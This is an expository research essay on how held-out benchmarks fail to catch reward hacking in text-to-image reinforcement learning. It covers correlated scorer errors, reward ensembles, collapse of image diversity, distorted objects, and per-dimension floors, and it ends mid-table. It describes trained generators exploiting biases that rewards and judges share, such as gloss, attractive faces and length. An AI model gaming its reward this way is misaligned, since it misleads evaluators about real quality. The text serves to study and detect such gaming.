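The prompt-match rating that Wang, Chen and colleagues left out of their composite could not detect the damage from Flow-GRPO training, because a flat drawing can still match its prompt. A worse failure occurs when the second score overrates the same outputs as the optimised reward, because the damage then raises both scores. A benchmark is evidence of a real gain only to the extent that its errors are independent of the reward's, and keeping it out of training does not make them independent.

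### A model of two correlated scores

The noise model that Gao and colleagues used treats a reward as true quality plus an error, and it extends naturally to a second score. The extension below is an illustration worked out here, not a published result, and real errors are unlikely to be so well behaved. Let P be the optimised reward, B the benchmark and X true quality, all on the same scale:

P = X + Z₁

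B = X + Z₂

Quality and both errors are normally distributed, and the errors are independent of quality. The errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ.

Now select outputs for a high reward. When P rises by one unit, the average of any other bell-curved quantity rises by its covariance with P, divided by the variance of P. The covariance of X with P is just Var(X). The covariance of B with P is larger if ρ is positive, because the errors then tend to rise together. So for each unit of reward:

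rise in true quality = Var(X) / (Var(X) + σ₁²)

rise in benchmark = (Var(X) + ρσ₁σ₂) / (Var(X) + σ₁²)

If quality and both errors have a variance of 1, the results are:

| Error correlation ρ | Rise in reward | Rise in benchmark | Rise in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

At ρ = 0.5, the benchmark appears to confirm three quarters of the gain, although only half of it is real. Negative correlation makes the benchmark understate the real gain. At ρ = −1, the benchmark would not move, and the strict rule would reject a real improvement.

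In this model, the benchmark can overstate a gain but can't show one where quality hasn't improved, because selecting on reward always raises quality somewhat along with the error. Training, however, can raise an error that both scores share without raising X at all, as with the generator that only sharpens its images. This gives a false pass even under the strict rule. It can happen even when ρ is small, since the shared error may vary very little among ordinary outputs and still be easy for training to increase.

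Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a more general formula. Take a model trained on a reward r with a KL penalty of strength λ, and suppose that training finds the best possible trade-off between the two. The gain in any second score r′ is then

Cov(r′, exp(r/λ) / E[exp(r/λ)])

where the covariance and the average E are over the starting model's outputs. If the scores are jointly bell-curved, this simplifies to Cov(r′, r)/λ, so the ratios in the table apply to penalised training as well as to selection. For other distributions the exponential matters a great deal. As the penalty weakens, it gives more and more weight to the outputs with the highest rewards, so the errors that count are the ones on those few outputs.

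### Several scores rising together

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, give an unusually clear example of rewards that agree with each other and disagree with people. They trained FLUX.1 Dev on HPSv2.1, an updated HPSv2, using several methods. They then applied other automatic scores and had trained annotators grade images for 500 prompts on a four-level scale. The last column gives the share of images graded "excellent" overall:

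| Model | HPSv2.1 (optimised) | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic | GenEval | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.115 | 5.87 | 0.678 | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 1.195 | 5.90 | 0.656 | 3.1% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 1.218 | 6.02 | 0.585 | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 23.03 | 1.223 | 6.03 | 0.668 | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 1.118 | 6.19 | 0.665 | 29.4% |

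ReFL, DanceGRPO and Direct-Align all raised the optimised reward and three other learned scores: PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. An evaluator who held out those three scores would have accepted all three runs under the strict rule, yet people gave the runs' images fewer top grades than the untrained model's. Shen and colleagues describe glossy surfaces and hard edge highlights in DanceGRPO's images, and cite earlier work that found popular rewards tend to prefer smooth images with little detail.

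GenEval scores fell in all three runs, and by a lot under DanceGRPO. GenEval's rules don't measure gloss, so the drop probably reflected different damage, but it would have led an evaluator to look more closely.

The falls in human grades are small, and part of each could be chance. The result for SRPO, the paper's own method, is harder to dismiss. SRPO scores each image twice with HPSv2.1, once with a phrase such as "realistic" added to the prompt and once with an unwanted style, and trains on the difference, so preferences that don't depend on the prompt mostly cancel out. The share of images people graded excellent rose more than fivefold, while the HPSv2.1 score did not change and ImageReward hardly moved. PickScore rose, but it differed by only 0.01 between SRPO and Direct-Align, although people gave SRPO more than seven times as many top grades.

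### Where the shared errors come from

PickScore and HPSv2 both start from the same version of CLIP, which is one source of shared errors. Wu and colleagues made HPSv2 by retraining only the last 20 layers of CLIP's image encoder and the last 11 of its text encoder, leaving the earlier layers unchanged. If the earlier image layers lose some visual detail, HPSv2 cannot recover it, and PickScore may well miss it too.

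Two rewards that start from the same network can still differ. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of models that fill in missing parts of images, found that PickScore, unlike HPSv2, favours dim lighting, simple compositions and muted colours. Shen and colleagues report that PickScore favours purple and HPSv2 favours reddish tones. These differences presumably come from the preference data or the later training. The errors of PickScore and HPSv2 may therefore correlate positively for smoothness and negatively for colour, and a single value of ρ averages over both. Averaging the two rewards can offset the colour biases, but not the smoothness bias.

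The training data overlap as well. Ma and colleagues gave HPSv3 a newer underlying network and many new images, but kept the 103,700 prompts from HPSv2's dataset, which came from sources such as COCO Captions and DiffusionDB. ImageReward's preference data also use DiffusionDB prompts. Ma and colleagues add that earlier preference models learned mostly from images made by Stable Diffusion and its variants. Most of these rewards therefore had little training on any style those generators rarely produced.

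Some shared errors come from the people who supplied the preferences, so neither a new network nor a new dataset removes them. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, showed 47 participants sets of four faces and told them that all were AI-generated, though two in each set were real photographs. Participants tended to rank the real face they found more attractive above the other real one, even when the instructions asked about image quality.

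The same bias appears in the rewards. Mannering and colleagues edited 100 faces along 40 attributes, one at a time, and correlated the strength of each edit with the score. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation for HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64) and HPSv3 (0.52). It was not among the top five for plain CLIP, which suggests that the bias came from the preference data and not from the network. The correlation was weaker for ImageReward (0.30), possibly because its annotators were told to judge prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness.

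Scoring attractive faces higher is clearly an error when the prompt is "a photo of an unattractive face", though not when the user wants attractive faces. Mannering and colleagues used ReNO to optimise HPSv2.1 for that prompt, starting from a generator that handled it well. The HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, and predicted attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. PickScore or HPSv3 would be a poor check on such a run.

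Two rewards can also share demographic biases. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that optimising images for either HPS or ImageReward turned varied human subjects into White ones, even though HPS starts from CLIP and ImageReward from BLIP. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found a strong imbalance in favour of White people in both Pick-a-Pic and HPSv2's dataset, which the rewards trained on them amplified.

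### Judges from the same family

Benchmarks that use a multimodal language model as the judge can share errors with rewards built from similar models. HPSv3 and VideoAlign are both built on Qwen2-VL. In the *FAIL* paper's HPSv3 experiment, the UniGenBench judge was Qwen-72B, from the same family as the reward. That may have contributed to the apparent false pass, although nobody measured the correlation between the judge's errors and the reward's. Such overlap is easy to overlook. To cancel out individual biases, Cai and colleagues combined three models to label the people in their videos, but two of the three were versions of Qwen.

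Question-based benchmarks may also share shortcuts. Ross, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *What makes a good metric?*, examined three metrics that score how well an image matches its prompt by asking a model questions about the image. The three correlated highly with each other, and all probably benefited from shortcuts such as the answering model's tendency to say yes.

Choosing a judge from another developer only partly avoids shared errors, at least for language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models that were both wrong gave the same answer. On one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On another, where chance was about 13%, their regression gives a rate of roughly 40% for two typical models with different developers and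 architectures, and about 14 points more for models that share both. So most of the agreement above chance was present even without a shared developer or architecture, and agreement was higher for more accurate models.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge from other vendors. Its data could not separate the possible causes, which include shared training habits and unwritten conventions that human raters follow. Such conventions could correlate errors because judges that break the same one look wrong in the same places.

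### The ensemble experiment

If separate rewards make different mistakes, combining them into an *ensemble* should make exploitation harder. In early tests, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving (2022) reported negative results, while Thomas Coste and colleagues (2023) argued that ensembles work well. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined when ensembles help and when they fail. They pretrained five copies of T5, a family of language models, from scratch at each of three sizes. *Pretraining* is the general first stage of training on web text. The copies of each size differed only in random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. For each task, the researchers then trained every copy five times, with different seeds, to act as a reward, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully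 in a dialogue, and summarising news articles without factual errors.

The 25 models performed almost identically on ordinary test data. For Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. They differed more under optimisation. When one reward model chose the best of n outputs, the others scored that output lower than it did, and those with a different pretraining seed scored it much lower. For the Reddit and dialogue tasks, two models with different pretraining seeds chose different outputs from 16 candidates more than half the time. Agreement between the reward models also fell during reinforcement learning, especially with a weak KL penalty.

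Even a change of random seed provides some independence, but the seed has to change in pretraining. A reward model that shares its pretraining with the optimised one is a weak check. Eisenstein and colleagues make this point about earlier work by Yuntao Bai and colleagues, who fitted two reward models to separate halves of a preference dataset, then trained a policy against one and evaluated it with the other. Both reward models had the same pretraining data, so the gap between their scores may have understated the reward hacking.

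Eisenstein and colleagues next combined five reward models at a time, usually by averaging their scores or taking the median. With best-of-n on Reddit summaries, the largest models gave these win rates over the original model's outputs:

| Reward that picked the output | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Average of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Average of five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

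The evaluator was an even larger T5 model trained on the same preference data as the rewards, so it might have shared their errors. The researchers therefore also used PaLM-2, a language model that had not seen the preference data, to choose between outputs. Its choices also favored ensembles, but they revealed more reward hacking in the reinforcement-learning runs, with win rates that declined as the trained model moved further from its starting point. This is direct evidence that a second score fitted to the same data can hide a decline.

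Ensembles did not stop every exploit. In the dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After reinforcement learning, the share was about 50% for models trained against the ensemble and against three of its five members individually. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. News summaries got shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that states little contains few errors. Each of these changes raised the scores from all the reward models, so averaging the scores could not correct the error.

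Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by where ensemble members tend to disagree. Their scores differ for answers near the boundary between good and bad, but far from the training data they may all extend the same pattern in the same direction. Optimisation tends to move outputs away from the boundary and into this region, where agreement among the members is least reliable.

### What averaging cannot remove

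Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since proved this limit. Suppose n rewards come independently from the same random process, such as repeated training runs, and let r̄ be the average reward over many draws from that process. As n grows, the true quality of a model trained optimally on the mean of the n rewards, with a fixed KL penalty, approaches that of a model trained on r̄, and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The ensemble therefore becomes as good as the true reward if r̄ equals the true reward, but if r̄ is biased, a larger ensemble converges on the policy for the biased reward.

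The theorem requires bounded rewards and an optimally trained model, and the paper includes no new ensemble experiments. Its main message doesn't depend on these details. If each of n errors has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ = 0.5, five rewards bring the variance down to 0.6σ², and no number of them can bring it below 0.5σ². Dividing σ² by this expression gives the number of fully independent scores that would do equally well:

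effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators per item. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. The nine judges' majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected from independent judges with the same individual accuracy. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

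These were text tasks, and image rewards could be either more correlated or less. Still, a paper that reports gains on five learned scores may have little more than one or two independent confirmations. The Flow-GRPO paper notes that PickScore, which it uses as a reward, overlaps with its evaluation metrics.

### Choosing a more independent check

Using different training data or a different network for the second score makes it less likely to share the first score's errors, but neither is enough alone. HPSv3 has a newer network than PickScore and still gives higher scores to attractive faces. ImageReward's weaker correlation suggests that giving annotators different instructions may help more with this kind of bias. A rule-based check such as GenEval uses no model of human taste, so it is unlikely to share a bias toward glossy images, though it covers only a few properties.

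Human checks avoid the errors a network makes on unfamiliar images, but not the biases that a reward learned from people. In Mannering and colleagues' study, attractiveness affected how participants ranked faces less when they ranked by image quality than by aesthetic preference, but it still had some effect. An evaluator who suspects such a bias should ask people about the specific quality at issue, not just which image they like.

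### Estimating the correlation

An evaluator can estimate the correlation from a few hundred human judgments. One way is to generate a pair of images for each prompt, one from the starting model and one from the trained model, and have several people choose the better one. The reward is wrong on a pair if it scores the other image higher, and the same goes for the benchmark. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of pairs on which each is wrong, and p₁₂ the share on which both are. The correlation between the two kinds of error is then

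φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the reward is wrong on 30% of pairs and the benchmark on 25%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on 7.5%. If both are wrong on 17.5%, φ is about 0.5. This coefficient is for right-or-wrong choices, so it will not exactly equal the ρ of the bell-curve model, but it serves the same practical purpose. It also works even though learned rewards have no common unit. Kim and colleagues used a variant for numerical ratings. They subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences.

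Noise in the human judgments can make two scores look more dependent than they are. If an evaluator computes each score's error by subtracting the same numerical human rating, that rating's noise enters both errors. If the true errors are independent with variance 1, and a single rater's noise also has variance 1, the apparent correlation is 0.5. Averaging ten raters with independent noise lowers it to about 0.09.

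An error correlation measured on the starting model's outputs can't safely be reused for every run, because the starting model rarely produces the outputs that training will favour. For example, a reward and a benchmark might have independent errors of variance 1, except that both overrate one kind of image by 5 points. If that kind makes up one in a thousand of the starting model's outputs, the error correlation is only 0.02. If training raises its share to half, the correlation rises to 0.86, although neither scorer has changed. If it makes up all of the trained model's outputs, the correlation drops to zero, because both scores are too high by the same constant. Comparing images from the trained model with images from the starting model still reveals the problem, because both scorers keep rating the trained model's image higher when people don't.

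Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from traffic control of a correlation that held only before optimisation. Under typical human driving, higher average speed went with shorter commutes, so speed looked like a good proxy, but a policy optimised for speed did worse on the true objective than human drivers. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) addresses this problem by training against the worst reward consistent with a given correlation. This gave better worst-case results than an earlier method in several environments.

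Best-of-n sampling can reveal some of the errors that training would exploit. Before any training, an evaluator can draw many outputs from the starting model, keep those with the highest reward, and have people label them. People then label the outputs that the formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues weights most heavily. In the example above, a thousand draws would contain one overrated image on average, and its extra 5 points would usually put it at or near the top. An exploit that the starting model produces once in a billion outputs would not appear, so the evaluator would still need to label some of the trained model's images.

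## Losses that neither score records

A reward and a benchmark can have entirely independent errors and still give a false pass, if training damages something that neither of them measures. *Flow-GRPO* contains a clear example. Besides the runs on GenEval and text accuracy, Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, again with and without a KL penalty:

| | Start | No penalty | With penalty |
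|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore on test prompts (optimised) | 21.72 | 23.41 | 23.31 |
| Aesthetic | 5.39 | 6.15 | 5.92 |
| DeQA | 4.07 | 4.16 | 4.22 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| PickScore on DrawBench | 22.34 | 23.56 | 23.53 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.33 | 3.57 | 3.66 |

Every score rose in the run without the penalty, so that run passes the strict rule with any benchmark. But the generator produced only one style, and different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures for the same prompt. The pictures stayed varied in the run with the penalty.

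The two runs have similar scores, and an evaluator choosing by Aesthetic score would pick the collapsed one. The run that kept its variety had a PickScore gain only about 6% smaller and needed some extra training time. Liu and colleagues noticed the collapse by looking at the pictures and did not measure it.

### Why an average over images misses repetition

All the scorers in the table rate one image at a time, and the benchmark reports the average. Suppose someone asks for four portraits of a sailor, and the images score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, for an average of 0.8. A generator that returned the first portrait four times would average 0.9, although most people who ask for four portraits want a choice.

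A generator trained to maximize its average score would lose variety even if the scorer judged every image perfectly, because the average is highest when the generator produces only the best-scoring image. Switching to a scorer with different training data therefore doesn't help with this loss, though it might help with a shared bias towards glossy skin.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, show how the training objective leads there. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal trained generator gives each image a probability proportional to

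(its probability under the starting model) × exp(reward / β)

Two images that the starting model produces equally often might have rewards 0.1 apart, a difference that could easily be noise in the scorer. At β = 1, the trained generator produces the higher-scoring image 1.1 times as often as the other. At β = 0.1 the ratio is 2.7, and at β = 0.01 it is about 22,000. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the image with the highest reward, provided there is only one.

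Real training runs stop well short of that limit, but the paper's plots show the range of outputs shrinking steadily during GRPO training. The KL penalty also protects against this less than its formula suggests, because training computes it only on images that the generator still produces. Once a kind of image stops appearing, there is little to bring it back.

Whether lost variety counts as a loss of true quality depends on the use. Someone who needs one good picture of a sailor may not care that everyone else gets the same sailor. A designer who wants several ideas to choose from will care a lot, and so will anyone who uses generated images to train another model.

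### Measuring variety within a prompt

The usual remedy is to generate several images for each prompt and measure how far apart they are. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, convert each image into a list of features e with a vision network, DINOv3, and compute

diversity = average over all pairs of (1 − cosine similarity of eᵢ and eⱼ)

Identical images score zero. The paper used this to compare ordinary GRPO without a KL penalty with its own method, also called GARDO. GARDO applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose reward looks suspiciously high next to two other scorers, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. It also periodically resets the reference model to the current one. A further term boosts above-average images that differ from their nearest neighbour in the group. In these results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, diversity is evidently multiplied by 100:

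| Run | Optimised reward | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIPScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 22.40 | 0.83 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 21.82 | 0.61 | 27.9 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Text, GARDO without diversity term | 0.91 | 22.41 | 0.87 | 28.7 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
| Text, GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 0.92 | 28.7 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 0.73 | 28.4 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
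| GenEval, GARDO without diversity term | 0.95 | 22.10 | 0.90 | 28.6 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 0.95 | 29.4 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The runs without a penalty lost 17% and 29% of their diversity. Most of their other scores also fell, so a dual-metric test would probably have rejected them anyway. The text run with GARDO but without its diversity term came closer to wrongly passing. Its CLIPScore and ImageReward rose and its PickScore held steady, while its diversity fell by 9%. An evaluator who used HPSv3 would have rejected this run, but not because of its lost diversity.

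With the diversity term, the GenEval run ended up more varied than the starting model. Some of this increase may be inflation, because the training term and the measurement both use distances between DINOv3 features, which in effect made diversity part of the optimised reward.

Measuring diversity with a different network would help settle this. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* uses DreamSim, and *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) uses both DreamSim and LPIPS, two measures of how different a pair of images looks. The second paper also distinguishes diversity collapse from *semantic collapse*, in which the content becomes unrecognisable. An evaluator needs to check for both, because images garbled in different ways would get a high diversity score.

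Researchers can also compare diversity at equal reward. Liu, Li and colleagues did this for their own method, DRIFT, which adds noise to the prompts and rewards differences within each group of images. They report that DRIFT gives 4% to 81% more diversity than competing methods at matched scores for the training task. This wide range suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the reward and the competing method.

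### Variety across prompts

A generator can also lose variety between prompts, for example by giving a glossy finish to a watercolour, a photograph and a minimalist poster alike. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this, DivGenBench, in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. It has 3,200 prompts, 800 each on people's identity, artistic style, layout and photographic tone. The prompts explicitly specify different things, and each group has its own measure of how widely the outputs vary.

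Chen and colleagues blame the collapse on biases in the reward, whereas Liu, Li and colleagues consider it inherent in the objective. The two explanations fit different kinds of collapse. A model can learn to repeat one excellent portrait for every seed even if the scorer makes no mistakes. An oily, heavily rendered image for a minimalist poster prompt should score poorly because its style doesn't match the prompt, so a model learns to produce it only if the scorer is wrong. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, HPSv2.1 gave such an image a high score and a person gave it a low one. A better reward could therefore fix the loss of stylistic variety across prompts but not the repetition within a prompt.

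### Comparing whole sets of images

*FID* (Fréchet inception distance) compares the generated images as a set with a set of real ones. It extracts features from both sets and compares their averages and their spread. For a single feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the distance is

(μ_generated − μ_real)² + (σ_generated − σ_real)²

If real images average 5 on the feature with a standard deviation of 1, and the generator produces exactly 5 every time, the means match but the distance is 1. The full version does the same with thousands of features at once, and a lower distance is better.

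Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, tested this on SiT, which generates images of objects from the categories in the ImageNet photo collection. Training it on ImageReward until the reward levelled off raised its FID from 8.30 to 34.26, and the examples show repetitive pictures with odd rainbow patterns. They then trained the original model on FID itself, which lowered its FID to 5.77. At each step they replaced 50 images in a set of 5,000 with new ones and rewarded the new images according to the FID of the altered set.

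FID was the optimised reward in that last run, so other measures are better evidence of a real gain. A distance computed from a different network's features fell from 230 to 165, so the gain is unlikely to come only from exploiting FID. But *recall*, which estimates how much of the range of real images the generator covers, fell from 0.753 to 0.726, while a related measure, coverage, rose from 0.870 to 0.895. FID combines realism and variety, so it can improve while one aspect of variety gets slightly worse.

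For the same reason, repetition alone can't explain the jump to 34.26; the rainbow patterns must have contributed. FID might rise somewhat even in a successful run, because preference training is supposed to move images away from the average photograph. FID also needs a suitable set of real images for comparison. ImageNet supplies one for each of its categories, but there is none for a prompt about a purple hill with a black cube on it. Pairwise distances are more practical for open-ended prompts.

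### Distorted objects

Most scorers fail to detect some losses that are visible in a single image. Hong and colleagues studied structural artefacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. They trained the generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards: the preference reward HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, a multimodal model (ORM) tuned to judge the match between image and prompt, and HPS and Grounding DINO together.

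Much of the damage did appear in other scores, because of the conflict between preference and prompt match described earlier. Training on ORM lowered preference scores much as training on the detector did. Both also lowered DeQA and reduced the images to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated colours, and its metrics began to collapse soon after step 1,200. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours were still unnatural. PickScore, UnifiedReward and VQAScore, another measure of prompt match, did not rise consistently under any of the rewards.

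The artefacts, however, appeared under all four rewards. To find out whether existing scorers could detect them, Hong and colleagues ran nine of them, including a new one of their own, on the 202 image pairs described earlier. Accuracy counts a tie as half right:

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Defective image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
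| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Random guessing, without ties, would give a result between about 0.43 and 0.57 in 95% of such tests. The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA fall below that range, so they tended to rate the defective image higher on these pairs. This is surprising for MANIQA, which was built to assess image quality. UnifiedReward was right in 86 of the 110 cases where it gave the two images different scores, but it usually rounded both to the same score.

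The last row shows the paper's own detector, which prompts a multimodal language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to judge whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts and uses the probability of "no" as the score. An automatic procedure refined the wording of the question on about 200 labelled images. The detector's accuracy may be slightly inflated because the test pairs are the same kind of example, but its lead over the other scorers is large.

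Hong and colleagues also ran the trained generators on WISE, a held-out benchmark on which GPT-4o rates consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. They did this for two sizes of Janus-Pro, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters:

| Reward | Total, 1B | Realism, 1B | Total, 7B | Realism, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 0.2783 | 0.3550 | 0.4685 | 0.5470 |
| HPS | 0.3587 | 0.4515 | 0.4514 | 0.4745 |
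| Grounding DINO | 0.3293 | 0.4100 | 0.4689 | 0.5170 |
| ORM | 0.3703 | 0.4750 | 0.4852 | 0.5800 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.3787 | 0.4805 | 0.5161 | 0.5697 |

For the smaller model, the total and realism both rose under every reward, although the researchers found artefacts throughout. These gains are not necessarily false passes. Hong and colleagues report that none of the rewards meaningfully raised their detector's score during training, so training failed to remove the artefacts, but it may not have added more.

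Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern on another benchmark, EvalAlign. Their supplement gives the smaller model's score for *faithfulness*, which covers whether objects and bodies look plausible. The score started at 0.764 and moved by at most 0.02 under the four rewards, but it reached between 0.876 and 0.930 when the researchers added the artefact detector to each reward. So the small generator may really have improved in other respects while its distorted objects stayed about as common. A developer reading only the WISE totals would not have known that the distortions remained.

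### Content and styles that nobody requested

Prompt-match benchmarks mostly check whether the requested things are present. They rarely check for unrequested additions, and they cannot check the style when the prompt names none. Training can therefore change the style or what the generator adds without lowering the score.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found such losses in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, which introduces a learned reward that scores an image from the generator's internal representation of it instead of the finished pixels. This takes much less compute. They used the reward to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a faster version of Flow-GRPO and held out PickScore as a check. Both scores rose early on. Much later, at around step 780, the generator was adding human figures to scenes whose prompts mentioned no people. It also drifted towards an animated or illustrated look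 when the prompt did not ask for realism.

By then, PickScore had stalled or begun to fall, which would have warned an evaluator who followed the whole curve but might not have shown up in a comparison of the two endpoints. Liu, Yang and colleagues attribute the figures to their reward, which tends to score images with people higher. If a benchmark judge also scores attractive faces higher, the extra people would look like an improvement.

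The evidence consists of selected examples, with no count of how often either change occurred. Both changes would be fairly easy to count. An evaluator could generate images from a few hundred prompts that mention no people, before and after training, and use a person detector to find the share that contain a person. The evaluator could also measure the share of illustrations among images whose prompts name no style. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly counted lists among the trained model's text answers.

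A change in such a count isn't necessarily a loss. A few pedestrians may improve a street scene. But if people appear in nearly every landscape, users who want an empty one will have trouble getting it, even though each picture may look fine by itself. This method requires someone to suspect what has changed before they can count it, which usually means looking through a large random sample of images.

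### Averages that hide a loss

Even when a benchmark does measure the property that got worse, its headline number can conceal the fall, as it largely did for Helios. The WISE total is

0.7 × consistency + 0.2 × realism + 0.1 × aesthetic quality

When Hong and colleagues trained the larger Janus-Pro on Grounding DINO, realism fell by 0.030 and aesthetic quality by 0.009, while consistency rose by 0.0105. The weighted changes, −0.0060, −0.0009 and +0.0074, almost cancel. The total rose from 0.4685 to 0.4689, so the run technically passes the strict rule.

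With more dimensions, an average can hide a much larger loss. These figures are invented, for a benchmark with ten equally weighted dimensions scored from 0 to 100:

| Dimension | Start | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects present | 82 | 87 | +5 |
| Counting | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| Colour | 78 | 82 | +4 |
| Position | 55 | 62 | +7 |
| Lettering | 40 | 45 | +5 |
| Style | 80 | 83 | +3 |
| Actions | 62 | 66 | +4 |
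| Relationships | 58 | 63 | +5 |
| Lighting | 75 | 79 | +4 |
| Anatomy | 70 | 40 | −30 |
| **Average** | **66.0** | **67.3** | **+1.3** |

An average score can rise even if the generator can no longer draw hands. With ten equally weighted dimensions, a 30-point fall in one is offset by gains of about 3.3 points in each of the other nine.

A *floor* for each dimension prevents this. The run passes only if the average rises and no dimension falls by more than a margin m:

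ΔB > 0 and ΔBₖ ≥ −m for every dimension k

With m = 5, the hypothetical run fails on anatomy. Floors also make the verdict depend less on the weights, because no gain elsewhere can offset a fall below the floor.

Setting the floor at zero would reject at least one run that looks like a real improvement. When Hong and colleagues trained the larger Janus-Pro on HPS together with their artefact detector, realism on WISE rose from 0.547 to 0.661 and the total from 0.469 to 0.488, but consistency fell by less than 0.01. A margin of 0.02 would accept this run and reject the one trained on Grounding DINO, although such a margin is easy to find after seeing the results.

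Floors also make a run more likely to fail by chance, because each extra dimension can fail. Suppose training changed nothing and the ten measured changes varied independently around zero. With a margin of one standard error, the run would fail on at least one dimension 82% of the time, and with a margin of two, 21% of the time. Reducing this to 5% requires a margin of about 2.6 standard errors. If each dimension has only a tenth of the prompts, its standard error will also be about three times that of the average. Floors on a benchmark of ordinary size can therefore catch a collapse but will often miss a slight decline.

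A floor can apply only to something the evaluator measures. No floor on the reported scores would have stopped Flow-GRPO's PickScore run, because every score in its table went up. The evaluator would have needed to generate several images per prompt and set a floor on the average distance between them. On He and colleagues' diversity scale, a floor 10% below the starting model would be about 19.7. Both of their runs trained without a penalty would fall below it, and the text run that lost 9% would narrowly pass.

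## When the held-out benchmark drifts, is noisy or becomes a target

Floors and margins help only if a change in the benchmark score reflects a change in the images. Most benchmarks keep the same judge for years and use a few hundred prompts, which developers test on repeatedly, so the scores can be biased or change by chance. A benchmark also loses its value as a check once developers tune their generators to it.

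### The GenEval audit

GenEval has 553 prompts, which describe one or two kinds of object, sometimes with a colour, a count from two to four, or a position. Its detector was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. When the benchmark came out in 2023, its results matched human judgments on 83% of images, and on 91% of the images where the annotators all agreed.

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, repeated the comparison with one image per prompt from each of eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. For six of them, they added a second set of images made with *rewriting*, in which a language model expands the prompt before the generator receives it. Three annotators judged whether each image matched its original prompt, and the majority decided. They made 23,226 annotations in total, and all three agreed on 85.1% of the images.

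| Generator | GenEval | People | People minus GenEval | GenEval, rewritten | People, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
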